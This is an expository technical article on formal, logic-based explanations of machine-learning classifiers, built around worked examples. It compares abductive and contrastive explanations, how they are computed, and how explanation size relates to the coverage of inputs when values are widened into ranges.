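# How far logic-based explanations of single decisions generalise: coverage versus explanation size

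## What does a logic-based explanation guarantee, and for which inputs?

Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why a machine-learning model gave the output it did, and much of their work concerns classifiers. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, treats decision trees, random forests and neural networks alike as functions that map each input to one of a finite number of classes. In the branch called logic-based explanation, or formal explanation, researchers write such a function as a set of constraints and then prove which parts of an input were enough to force its class. They have worked on this branch in its present form since 2018.

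A logic-based explanation comes with a proof that, among all the inputs the model accepts, every one that meets the explanation's conditions gets the same label. Better-known explanation tools, such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, offer no such proof, because they test the model on a sample of inputs and report what seems to matter. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) gives an example of an Anchors rule for an iris that a model labels versicolor. The rule says that if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is above 1.5, the flower is versicolor. It is easy to read and applies to many flowers, but a flower that Anchors never sampled may meet both conditions and get a different label.

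### One decision and its explanation

A classifier's input has one value for each feature. A feature's domain is the set of values it may take, and the feature space is the set of all inputs the classifier accepts. An instance is the input whose class is being explained.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, use a small medical example. The classifier takes a person's blood type (A, B, AB or O), age (between 20 and 80) and weight (between 50 and 150). It predicts a high risk of some disease if the age is at least 60 and the weight is at least 80, and a low risk otherwise, so blood type has no effect. The instance is a 65-year-old with blood type A who weighs 85, written (A, 65, 85), and the classifier predicts high risk.

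Write $\mathbb{F}$ for the feature space, $\kappa(x)$ for the class of an input $x$, $v$ for the instance and $c$ for its class. A set $X$ of features is a *weak abductive explanation* of the instance if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

That is, every input $x$ that agrees with the instance on $X$ has class $c$. A set of features with this property is *sufficient*. The full set of features is always sufficient, but only trivially, because no input other than the instance itself agrees with it on every feature. An *abductive explanation*, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) list "sufficient reason" and "prime implicant" among its other names.

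The example has exactly one AXp, {age, weight}. Fixing both values guarantees the same prediction for any blood type. Age alone is not enough, because the classifier predicts low risk for a 65-year-old who weighs 60. Nor is weight, because it also predicts low risk for a 30-year-old who weighs 85.

So the proof covers only people aged exactly 65 who weigh exactly 85, which is four points of the feature space, one for each blood type. The classifier also puts a 66-year-old of the same weight at high risk, but the AXp does not imply this.

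The guarantee also covers only the class the model predicts, not whether that prediction is true or how confident the model is. If the model is wrong about the disease, a correct explanation will justify a wrong prediction. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) examines confidence in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees and take the class from the sign of the total. A total further from zero means higher confidence, but the definition of an AXp uses only the sign. One AXp can therefore cover both an input that the model classifies with near certainty and another whose total is close to zero. In the paper's experiments, the lowest confidence among the inputs an AXp covered was often well below the confidence of the instance being explained.

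For neural networks, the "for all $x$" in the definition often covers only part of the feature space. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) restricts $x$ to a neighbourhood of the instance, for example the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small $\epsilon$. A pixel outside such an explanation is irrelevant only as long as every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Any set that is sufficient over the whole feature space is also sufficient over the neighbourhood, but a set that is sufficient over the neighbourhood may not be sufficient over the whole space. Explanations restricted to a neighbourhood can therefore be much shorter without applying to more inputs, and their sizes are not comparable with those of explanations that hold everywhere.

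### Finding an explanation by deletion

The standard way to compute an AXp goes back to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018). The method starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and tests each feature once, in turn. To test a feature, it lets that feature and any already dropped vary over their whole domains. It then asks a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution, to look for a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different class. If there is none, the method drops the feature for good. Otherwise, it fixes the feature again and keeps it.

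On the running example, the algorithm goes like this:

| Feature on trial | Still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | age 65, weight 85 | none | drop |
| Age | weight 85 | (A, 30, 85), low risk | keep |
| Weight | age 65 | (A, 65, 60), low risk | keep |

This leaves {age, weight}. A single pass over the features is enough, because dropping more of them only adds inputs to the set the solver searches. A counterexample found early on, which showed that a feature had to be kept, is therefore still in that set at the end.

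The solver takes the fixed values, the domains and a description of the classifier as premises, and adds the negated conclusion, "the class is not $c$". If it finds that these constraints have no solution, the fixed features are sufficient, because a conclusion follows from premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true together.

The hard part is describing the classifier. For a boosted tree, Chagas and colleagues turn each path from root to leaf into an implication, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is at least 50,000, then this tree's output is −1", and add a constraint that the outputs sum to the wrong sign. A linear classifier needs only one linear inequality. Rocha Filho and colleagues point out that each check is then a linear program, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. Neural networks are harder to encode. The common ReLU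 neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the encoding needs a yes-or-no variable for every neuron to record which case applies. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver then has to search through the combinations, and in the worst case their number doubles with each neuron.

Computing an AXp takes one solver call per feature, and how long those calls take depends on the model. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, computed AXps for a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features. The 13 calls took 0.08 seconds on average. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, timed a method that solves a linear program for each feature on images of 784 pixels. It took over a minute per image on a modest processor, even though the classifier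 was linear.

Much recent work tries to make the checks faster. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first compute a rough range for each neuron by interval arithmetic. If the ranges alone show that the class cannot change, the solver is not needed; otherwise, they help to simplify its constraints. This cut explanation time by up to 89.26%. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, split the input domain into pieces and simplify the network on each piece. This saved over 40% of the time on some datasets with deeper networks, but on smaller networks the overhead often cancelled the gain. Boumazouza and colleagues report that exact solvers still do not scale to realistic large networks, so they use faster approximate bounds. Explanations certified with these bounds are always correct, but they may include a feature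 that an exact check would have removed.

### Why the order matters

An instance can have several AXps, and the order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which one it finds. In a small example from Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper, a model takes two integers and outputs class 2 if both are zero or less, and class 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), either number alone is enough to guarantee class 1. If the algorithm first tries letting the first number vary, the solver finds no counterexample, so the algorithm drops that number and keeps the second. Starting with the second number would leave the first as the explanation instead.

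The same case shows why we can't save time by testing every feature separately and dropping all those that pass. Each number passes on its own, but when both are free, class 1 is no longer guaranteed. Boumazouza and colleagues describe such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical".

The two AXps in that example have the same size, but AXps of the same instance can differ in size. Arenas and colleagues construct a classifier on two groups of yes-or-no features that answers "yes" if every feature in at least one of the groups is set to 1. When all features are 1, the instance has exactly two AXps, which are the two groups. Suppose the groups have 10 and 20 members. Once the deletion algorithm drops a feature, the rest of that feature's group can no longer guarantee the answer, so the algorithm drops them too and keeps the other group. The first feature it tries therefore determines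 which explanation it returns. A random order starts in the group of 10 one time in three, and the algorithm then returns an explanation of 20 features when 10 would have been enough.

An explanation is *subset-minimal* if none of its features is redundant, and *smallest* if no other explanation of the instance has fewer features. The deletion algorithm guarantees only subset-minimality. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses the same greedy procedure and states that subset-minimal explanations are good enough for its purpose, a common view. Trying to delete unimportant features first would probably produce smaller explanations. But knowing which features are unimportant requires much of the information the explanation is supposed to reveal, a circularity that Boumazouza and colleagues also note.

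Finding a smallest explanation is much harder in general. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues places the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists believe lies beyond NP, and the number of solver calls can grow exponentially with the number of features. Linear models are an exception. The classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it is easy to calculate how much fixing each feature raises the lowest score that the remaining free features could produce. A smallest explanation can be found by fixing features in order of this gain, largest first, until the lowest possible score passes the threshold. If this takes $k$ features, no smaller set can work, because even the $k-1$ largest gains were not enough. Fernandes and Rocha adapted this method to linear models that may also abstain. When the model did not abstain, their method found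 a smallest explanation of a 784-pixel image in about 23 milliseconds, while the method that solves one linear program per feature took more than a minute.

### Contrastive explanations and the duality

An AXp answers the question "why this class?". The natural counterpart is "why not another one?". A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, is a minimal set $Y$ of features whose values can change in such a way that the class changes, while all other features keep the instance's values:

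$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

The person in the example has two CXps, {age} and {weight}. Lowering either the age below 60 or the weight below 80 changes the prediction to low risk. The formula requires only that some change to the feature's value alters the prediction, so {age} is a CXp even though raising the age to 70 has no effect.

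*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The result adapts a theorem about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s.

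If a set of fixed features misses some CXp, all the features in that CXp are free, so the class can change and the fixed set is not sufficient. If the fixed set hits every CXp, no CXp lies wholly among the free features, so changing the free features cannot change the class. In the example, a set that hits both CXps, {age} and {weight}, must contain both features, which gives the AXp {age, weight}. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit this AXp are {age} and {weight}.

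A feature therefore belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp, a result that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a proposition. Blood type appears in no AXp and no CXp.

The duality also gives a way to find smallest explanations, which the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues already used. Their second algorithm picks a small set of features, runs the solver to find a counterexample, and records which features the counterexample changed. The next candidate is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every record so far. A possible run on the running example starts with the empty set. The solver returns (O, 30, 60), which differs from the instance on all three features. The algorithm tries {blood type} next and gets (A, 30, 60), so the explanation must include age or weight. It tries {age} and gets (A, 65, 60), so weight must be included.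 It tries {weight} and gets (A, 30, 85), so age must be included too. It then tries {age, weight}, the solver finds no counterexample, and the algorithm stops. This explanation is as small as possible, because every explanation must contain a feature from every record and no smaller set does.

This method takes five checks, where deletion needed three, and it must also compute the hitting sets, which is itself NP-hard. Still, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern MILP and MaxSAT solvers (the latter satisfy as many logical conditions as possible) can handle hitting sets in practice, and that this method is often faster than searching directly for a smallest explanation.

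### An exact proof about almost nothing

None of this changes how many people the explanation in the example applies to. The classifier assigns high risk to everyone aged 60 to 80 who weighs 80 to 150. In a plot of age against weight, that is a rectangle with an area of 1,400 out of 6,000, or about 23% of all combinations. The AXp covers a single point in that rectangle, which is 0% of its area.

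The same holds whenever an AXp fixes at least one real-valued feature. The inputs that share the exact value form a slice of the feature space with no thickness, so its volume is zero however many other features are free. Labbaf and colleagues write that abductive explanations result in "zero-volume spaces". The AXps in their heart-attack experiment fixed about eight of the 13 features on average. Rounding reduces the problem a little. If a hospital records age in whole years, then 65 is one of 61 possible values and the slice has some thickness. Features with a handful of categories, such as blood type, are barely affected. But a patient whose weight differs from the instance's by half a kilogram still needs a new proof, even when the classifier gives both the same prediction.

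Rocha Filho and colleagues give the example of a medical analysis that applies to patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old. It would be more useful to know that the analysis also holds for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. An AXp comes with a proof, but only for exact values of the features it includes, while Anchors gives ranges like these without a proof. Proven ranges are difficult to find because the conditions must be wide enough to cover a worthwhile share of the feature space without letting in a single exception.

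## Is a shorter explanation always a more general one?

A shorter explanation is not always more general. If every feature has two possible values and every combination of values can occur, the explanation with the fewest features also applies to the most inputs. But if some features have more values than others, or an explanation gives ranges, a short explanation can apply to far fewer inputs than a longer explanation of the same decision. The answer also depends on how researchers count the inputs, which they do in several ways.

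### How to measure coverage

The *coverage* of an explanation is the set of inputs that meet its conditions. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) compares coverages by set inclusion, so one explanation is more general than another if it covers every input the other covers and at least one more. For the patient in the running example, "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150" is more general than "age 65 and weight 85", regardless of which patients come to the hospital.

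Comparing explanations by inclusion requires no assumption about which inputs are common, but it leaves many pairs unranked. "Age 65" covers 65-year-olds of any weight and "weight 85" covers people of any age who weigh 85, so neither contains the other. If every combination of values can occur, this is true of any two different AXps of one instance. For one AXp to cover every input that another covers, its fixed values would have to be a subset of the other's. The larger set would then contain a redundant feature, so it would not be an AXp. Ranking two AXps by generality therefore requires a numerical measure.

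One such number is the share of the feature space. A *region* $E$ allows one set or range of values $E_i$ for each feature $i$, so geometrically it is a box. If $D_i$ is the feature's whole domain, Izza and colleagues define the size of the region as

$$\mathrm{prop}(E) = \prod_i \frac{|E_i|}{|D_i|}.$$

In the widened running example, blood type can take any value, so it contributes a factor of 1. The ages from 60 to 80 make up 20 of the 60 years in the domain, or 1/3, and the weights from 80 to 150 make up 70 of 100 units, or 0.7. The product is about 0.23, which matches the area of the high-risk rectangle.

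This measure treats all inputs as equally likely. A 20-year-old who weighs 150 counts as much as someone of ordinary build, and blood type AB counts as much as the far more common type O. If a feature has no natural limits, Izza and colleagues use the range of its values in the training data, so a single outlier can change the result. Suppose the weight range came from hospital records and someone had mistyped one weight as 550. The domain would then run from 50 to 550, the condition "at least 80" would allow 470 of 500 units, and the rule's coverage would rise from 23% to 31% although no patients had been added.

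Izza and colleagues also offer a version based on data. For each feature, they find the share of training rows whose value falls in the allowed range, then multiply these shares. A mistyped weight barely affects the result, but multiplying is only correct if the features are independent. Suppose 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are at least 60 years old and 500 weigh at least 80. The product of the shares is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, but the number of patients who meet both conditions could be anything from 0 to 400. The error is clearest when a dataset records the same feature twice, such as height in both centimetres and inches. If an explanation gives a range for each that contains the same tenth of the patients, the product is 1%, although the explanation covers 10% of them.

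Counting the rows that meet all the conditions avoids this problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, call this count the *support* of a rule. Using credit data from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), they found this rule for one applicant: the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving credit burden above 73. They check such rules only against the rows of the dataset, so the rules are not proven to hold for new applicants. But rows can also be counted for explanations that are proven.

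The row count depends on the dataset. If there are few rows and many features, the only row inside the box may be the instance itself. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore also test explanations on artificial data. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, make 100 copies of the instance, shift each value by at most $d$, and count the copies that the explanation covers. In the running example, $d = 0.1$ corresponds to six years and ten units of weight, so the copies have ages from 59 to 71 and weights from 75 to 95. If the shifts are evenly spread, 11/12 of the ages and 3/4 of the weights fall in the widened ranges, and the rule covers about 69% of the copies. With $d = 0.01$, it covers all of them.

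Rocha Filho and colleagues warn that the choice of $d$ is crucial. Every method might cover all the copies if $d$ is too small, or none if it is too large. The second problem gets worse as the number of features grows. With 30 features, each with a 90% chance of staying within its range, only $0.9^{30}$ of the copies, or about 4%, satisfy all 30 conditions. Rocha Filho and colleagues used $d = 0.1$ for most datasets but 0.001 for the two with 30 and 34 features. The percentage of copies covered can show which of two methods does better on one dataset, but it is of little use for comparing datasets.

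They also report the mean width of the ranges, which is easy to mistake for coverage. The mean does not show how uneven the ranges are. Two ranges of widths 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two ranges of width 0.5, but the first pair covers an area of 0.09 and the second 0.25. The mean also leaves out features that the explanation does not mention, even though these have the widest range possible. For example, if an explanation has ranges of widths 0.9 and 0.3 and the first feature turns out to be irrelevant, dropping it produces a larger box that contains the old one, but the mean width falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This omission does not matter when two methods widen the same AXp, as in the experiments by Rocha Filho and colleagues, but it would make comparisons between explanations with different features misleading.

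### When the smallest explanation covers the most

Suppose there are $n$ features, each with two values, and an explanation fixes $k$ of them. Each of the other $n-k$ features can take either value, so the explanation covers

$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2}_{n-k} = 2^{\,n-k}$$

inputs, or a share of $2^{-k}$. Which features it fixes makes no difference. Every feature fewer doubles the coverage, so the smallest explanation covers the most inputs.

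In Arenas and colleagues' example with groups of 10 and 20 features, the shorter AXp covers $2^{20}$ inputs, just over a million, while the longer one covers $2^{10}$, or 1,024. An unlucky feature order in the deletion algorithm therefore reduces coverage by a factor of about a thousand.

The argument treats every combination of values as a possible input and gives each the same weight. Real datasets usually violate both assumptions. In a small example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 exactly when the first feature is 0, and the sample consists of the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Within this sample, the input (0, 1) has two one-feature explanations. "The first feature is 0" covers two rows. "The second feature is 1" covers only the input itself, so it has no exceptions in the sample. The explanations are equally long, but the first covers twice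 as many rows. The second is not sufficient over the whole feature space, because the classifier outputs 0 for (1, 1), which is missing from the sample.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, tested the link between size and coverage on image classifiers. They describe an image by concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they can keep in the model's internal representation or erase. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class when all the others are erased. For groups of images on which a model behaves the same way, such as all the ships it classifies correctly, they measured how many images share a given explanation. Across the models and datasets they tried, explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than those with three or more.

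This fits the doubling argument, but the counting method also favours short explanations. An image counts towards a set of concepts only if the set is minimal for that image. If "harbour" alone is enough to make the model answer "ship", then "harbour" and "sea" together are also enough, but the image does not count towards the pair. The explanations also record whether each concept is positively or negatively present in the image, and two images share an explanation only if all these signs match, so each added concept is one more sign that can differ.

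On the credit data, Chen and colleagues found the opposite, that rules gained support when they were allowed to be longer. Although every condition in these rules is a yes-or-no feature, the argument above doesn't rule this out, because many of the features are thresholds on the same underlying number. One might record whether an applicant's credit accounts are on average at most 48 months old, and another whether they are at most 69 months old. Everyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so the features are not independent, and the first covers fewer people. A rule with one strict threshold may therefore cover fewer applicants than a rule with two lenient ones.

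### Three ways for a short explanation to cover less

**A shorter explanation can be less general when some features have more values than others.** Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who come from district 7, one of 100 districts, or who answer "yes" to all three yes-or-no questions. An applicant who meets both conditions has two AXps, the district alone and the three answers together. There are 100 × 8 = 800 possible inputs. Fixing the district covers 8 of them (1/100), and fixing the three answers covers 100 (1/8). The three-feature explanation is more than twelve times as general as the one-feature explanation.

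When an explanation fixes exact values, the share of inputs it covers is the product of $1/|D_i|$ over the features it mentions. Fixing a feature with 100 values divides the coverage by 100, which is as much as fixing between six and seven yes-or-no features, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. Counting each feature as $\log_2 |D_i|$ instead of 1 would make size and coverage agree again. Izza and colleagues use logarithms in a similar way, to turn the product in their coverage measure into a sum that a solver can maximise. The ranking still depends on how finely the lender records the data. If it recorded only five large regions, and the model approved everyone in one of them, the region alone would cover 1/5 of the inputs, more than the three answers cover.

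Two explanations can mention the same features and still differ in coverage if one allows more values. In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) describe a patient, Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Their classifier judges her susceptible to a disease, and one sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has type A. The classifier would give the same answer if she had type B. Replacing "type A" with "type A or B" doubles the number of inputs the explanation covers, and it still mentions only two features.

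With numerical features, widening can also reverse which of two explanations is more general. Take three features that run from 0 to 1, and a classifier that answers "positive" if $x_1 \ge 0.9$, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both at least 0.2. The instance (0.95, 0.5, 0.5) meets both conditions and has two AXps, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. As long as the values are exact, the shorter one looks more general, because fixing $x_1$ leaves a plane of inputs while fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ leaves only a line, although both have zero volume.

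Widening the values as far as possible without changing the class turns each AXp into an *inflated explanation*. The first becomes $x_1 \ge 0.9$ and covers 0.1 of the feature space. The second becomes $x_2 \ge 0.2$ and $x_3 \ge 0.2$ and covers 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Together they make up the whole positive region, with volume 0.1 + 0.64 − 0.064 = 0.676. The two-feature explanation covers about 95% of all positive inputs and the one-feature explanation about 15%.

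These figures measure coverage as a share of the feature space, and real data could reverse the ranking again. If $x_1$ is above 0.9 in 70% of the recorded cases, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both above 0.2 in only 30%, the short explanation covers more than twice as many cases as the long one. So a claim that one explanation is more general than another means little unless the measure is known or one explanation covers everything the other covers.

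**Dropping a feature can itself reduce coverage.** In the two cases above, the broader explanation was also built on an AXp, so checking every AXp would find it. Sometimes the broader explanation isn't built on any AXp. One example is a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 that outputs "positive" if $x_1 \ge 0.9$, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 0.1. The instance is (0.95, 0.5).

Fixing $x_1$ at 0.95 guarantees a positive answer whatever $x_2$ is. Fixing $x_2$ at 0.5 does not, because $x_1$ could be 0. The only AXp is therefore $\{x_1\}$. It can be widened only to $x_1 \ge 0.9$, because the answer must stay positive for every value of $x_2$, including those below 0.1. The inflated explanation covers 0.1 of the space.

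But the box with $x_1 \ge 0.1$ and $x_2 \ge 0.1$ also contains the instance, and every input in it is positive too. It covers 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because excluding the lowest tenth of the range of $x_2$ allows the box to include another eight tenths of the range of $x_1$. This box does not qualify as an inflated explanation under the usual definition, which requires starting from an AXp and leaving all other features completely free. The test for a redundant feature checks only whether it can take all its values without changing the decision while the others stay at their values in the instance. Here $x_2$ is redundant at the point (0.95, 0.5), but a condition on it is very useful for describing points further away.

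There is no limit to how much coverage can be lost this way. If the thresholds are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and the instance is (0.995, 0.5), the widened AXp covers 0.01 while the larger box covers about 0.98. The larger box still does not contain the narrow one, which alone includes the input (0.995, 0.005), so set inclusion does not rank them.

In Izza and colleagues' experiments on real data, the more general explanations were sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. They compared ordinary inflated explanations of random forests (sets of decision trees that vote on the class) with those that cover the most feature space. On a lupus dataset, the broadest explanations were longer, averaging 1.8 features instead of 1.4, and raised coverage from 19.9% to 26.6%. On a wine dataset, they were much shorter, averaging 4.3 features instead of 11.2, and raised coverage from 1.5% to 3.5%.

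### What counts as short

So far, the size of an explanation has meant the number of features it mentions. This works for exact values, where each feature contributes one condition, but a range can have two ends, and a reader has to check both. "Height 180 cm and age 56" has two features and two conditions. "Height 175 to 185 cm and age 50 to 60" still has two features, but it has four conditions, one for each bound. Widening the values in this way therefore leaves the explanation's size unchanged when measured in features but doubles it when measured in conditions.

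Widening an explanation does not always make it longer, because a range that reaches the end of its domain needs only one bound. In the running example, nobody is older than 80 or heavier than 150, so the widened explanation is "age at least 60 and weight at least 80". That is as short as "age 65 and weight 85" by either count. If a range stops just short of the end of its domain, extending it to the end removes a bound and covers a few more inputs.

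Chen and colleagues measure size by *sparsity*, the number of yes-or-no features in a rule. These features are often thresholds, so a range with a lower and an upper limit counts as two. Ji and Darwiche use a third unit, the literal, which states a set of allowed values for one feature. "Type A, B or AB" is a single literal, and so is "type A". Counting the listed values instead would make the first three times as long as the second, unless it were written as "not type O". Measures based on the length of a formula therefore depend partly on the notation, and a figure for explanation size is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

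Whether size is counted in features, bounds or literals, a shorter explanation can have lower coverage. In the example with three numerical features, the narrow explanation has one of each, while the broad one has two of each.

### The case for brevity

Researchers who prefer short explanations mainly cite the limits of human attention. Fernandes and Rocha argue that people can more easily inspect, share and act on a smaller explanation. They work with a linear model that abstains when its score lies between two thresholds and leaves the case to a human expert, who then needs to see quickly where the uncertainty comes from. Long explanations are most common for these abstentions. An explanation of a positive prediction only has to guarantee that the score stays above a threshold, but an explanation of an abstention has to guarantee that the score stays between the two thresholds, which tends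 to require more features.

Rocha Filho and colleagues justify short explanations by citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how much people can keep in mind at once, and Cooper and Amgoud also appeal to cognitive limits. Miller studied tasks such as telling tones apart and repeating lists of items. His results support the claim that there is a limit, but they do not show that people understand a rule with three conditions better than one with four. Studies of people using explanations are better evidence on that point.

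Canizales and colleagues add Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the account with the fewest elements. They want an explanation to be selective so that it does not overwhelm the reader with unnecessary information. This is a strong argument against redundant conditions, but a weaker one against the second condition in the last example above, $x_2 \ge 0.1$. That condition is not needed to justify the one decision, but without it the explanation would apply to only an eighth as many inputs.

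### The case for breadth

Izza and colleagues assume that a person will receive only one explanation. They recommend the most general one because it has "the broadest applicability" and is therefore most likely to seem sensible. In one of their examples, they widen the explanation of a man's risk of disease from his exact height and weight to any height from 1.80 to 2.50 m and any weight from 90 to 150 kg.

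A broad explanation can also reveal more about the decision. Ji and Darwiche point out that "type A" suggests that type A matters in itself, while "type A or B" shows that Susan's blood type matters only because it is neither AB nor O. Rocha Filho and colleagues expect a similar benefit for banks, which could see how a model treats ranges of incomes and credit histories instead of one applicant's exact figures.

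The third argument is about trust. Chen and colleagues warn that if a reason holds for one customer but not for another, customers may stop believing the reasons they receive. A rule without exceptions avoids this. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) set out the method for building such rules in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, again applied to credit risk. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) argues that users will trust a rule more if many cases support it, and treats finding the simplest rule and finding the rule with the most support as separate optimisation problems.

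In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an applicant whose loan the model would deny might read that "all other 594 past applicants" with an average of less than 48 months in file were also predicted to default. The rule has only one condition and covers many applicants, so an explanation can be both short and general. But the 594 are predicted defaults, not actual ones, so the number shows only that the model is consistent. If the model is consistently wrong about applicants with short credit histories, such a large number will make the mistake look better founded.

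An explanation can also cover a large share of the feature space but very few real cases. More than half of the range from 1.80 to 2.50 m lies above 2.10 m, where a hospital will have almost no patients, yet this measure counts every centimetre equally. The problem is more with the measure than with the aim of wide coverage. If coverage were measured by counting rows in the dataset, heights above 2.10 m would add almost nothing, but in a small dataset, ranges that will matter for future patients would also add nothing.

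### Which aim comes first?

If size and coverage conflict, one can optimise either first and use the other to break ties. Cooper and Amgoud optimise coverage first. They discard any explanation whose coverage lies strictly inside that of another, then remove redundant features from the rest. The order can matter when some combinations of values are impossible. When all combinations are possible, they prove that this procedure yields exactly the AXps for explanations with fixed values, so requiring minimality from the start gives the same result. Their proof does not carry over to ranges, as the box of 0.81 shows.

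Chen and colleagues (2021) put length first but allow some leeway. They compute the length of the shortest rule that has no exceptions in the data, allow zero, one or two extra conditions, and look for the rule with the most support within that limit. On their credit data, the shortest rules needed about three features on average, and Chen and colleagues considered much longer rules too complex for users. In the example with two numerical features, a limit of one feature would give the strip that covers 0.1, and allowing one more would give the box that covers 0.81.

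## How can the values in an explanation be widened without losing the proof?

The solver that checks whether a set of features is sufficient can also check whether a fixed value can safely be widened to a set or range of values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) turns this check into a procedure called inflation. The procedure starts from an AXp, so features outside the AXp can already take any value. It then goes through the AXp's features in some order, tries further values for each, and keeps them only if the solver finds no input that fits the widened explanation but gets a different class.

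The result is a set of allowed values $E_j$ for each feature $j$ in the AXp $X$, such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \in X} x_j \in E_j\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

Each $E_j$ contains the instance's own value $v_j$, and adding any further value to $E_j$ while the other sets stay the same would break the guarantee.

### Adding categories one at a time

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group (junior, adult or senior) and the colour of the car. It never predicts a risk for adults. For juniors and seniors, it predicts a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. For a junior driver with a red car, the only AXp contains both features.

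The procedure might start with the age group. It adds "adult", but the solver finds a counterexample, an adult with a red car, so the procedure removes "adult". It then adds "senior", the solver finds no counterexample, and "senior" stays. For the colour, it keeps blue, green and black and rejects silver and white. After seven checks, the explanation is "junior or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car". It covers eight of the 18 possible inputs, whereas the AXp covered one. These eight are all the inputs that the classifier labels risky.

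The procedure never needs to retry a rejected value. As in the deletion algorithm, later changes only add inputs to the set the solver searches, so the counterexample that ruled out the value stays in that set.

No feature in an AXp can widen to its whole domain, because the feature would then be redundant and the AXp would not contain it. A yes-or-no feature therefore can't widen at all, since adding its other value would complete the domain.

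Izza and colleagues start from an AXp to save time, because fewer features then need widening. They say the procedure could also start with every feature fixed, and that the features that do not widen to their whole domain would then form an AXp. This is not always true, and the exceptions can be useful. For example, the earlier classifier answers "positive" if $x_1 \ge 0.9$, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both at least 0.1. For the instance (0.95, 0.5), the only AXp is $\{x_1\}$. If the procedure starts with both features fixed and widens $x_1$ first, $x_1$ can go down to 0.1, because $x_2$ is still 0.5. Then $x_2$ can also go down to 0.1. Neither feature widens to its whole domain, yet $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is not an AXp. The result is the box that covers 0.81. If the procedure widens $x_2$ first, $x_2$ widens completely, and the result is the strip that covers 0.1.

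### Pushing numeric bounds outward

A real-valued feature has infinitely many values, so the procedure cannot try them all. It first checks whether the upper bound can move to the end of the domain. If not, it raises the bound by a fixed step until the solver finds a counterexample, then goes back one step. It does the same for the lower bound.

Another of the paper's examples is a classifier that grades students. There are marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz ($Q$), an exam ($X$), homework ($H$) and an optional research project ($R$). The final score is

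$$S = \max(0.3\,Q + 0.6\,X + 0.1\,H,\ R),$$

and the grade is A if $S$ is at least 9, B if it is at least 7 but below 9, and lower otherwise. A student with a quiz mark of 5, an exam mark of 10, a homework mark of 5 and a project mark of 8 scores 8 and gets a B.

The deletion algorithm tries the features in the order $Q, X, H, R$. It keeps the quiz, because a quiz mark of 10 would raise the score to 9.5 and the grade to A. It drops the exam and the homework, because with the quiz at 5 they can raise the weighted sum to at most 8.5, which is too low for an A, and the project mark secures a B even if they are poor. It keeps the project, because a project mark of 10 would mean an A. The AXp is "quiz 5 and project 8".

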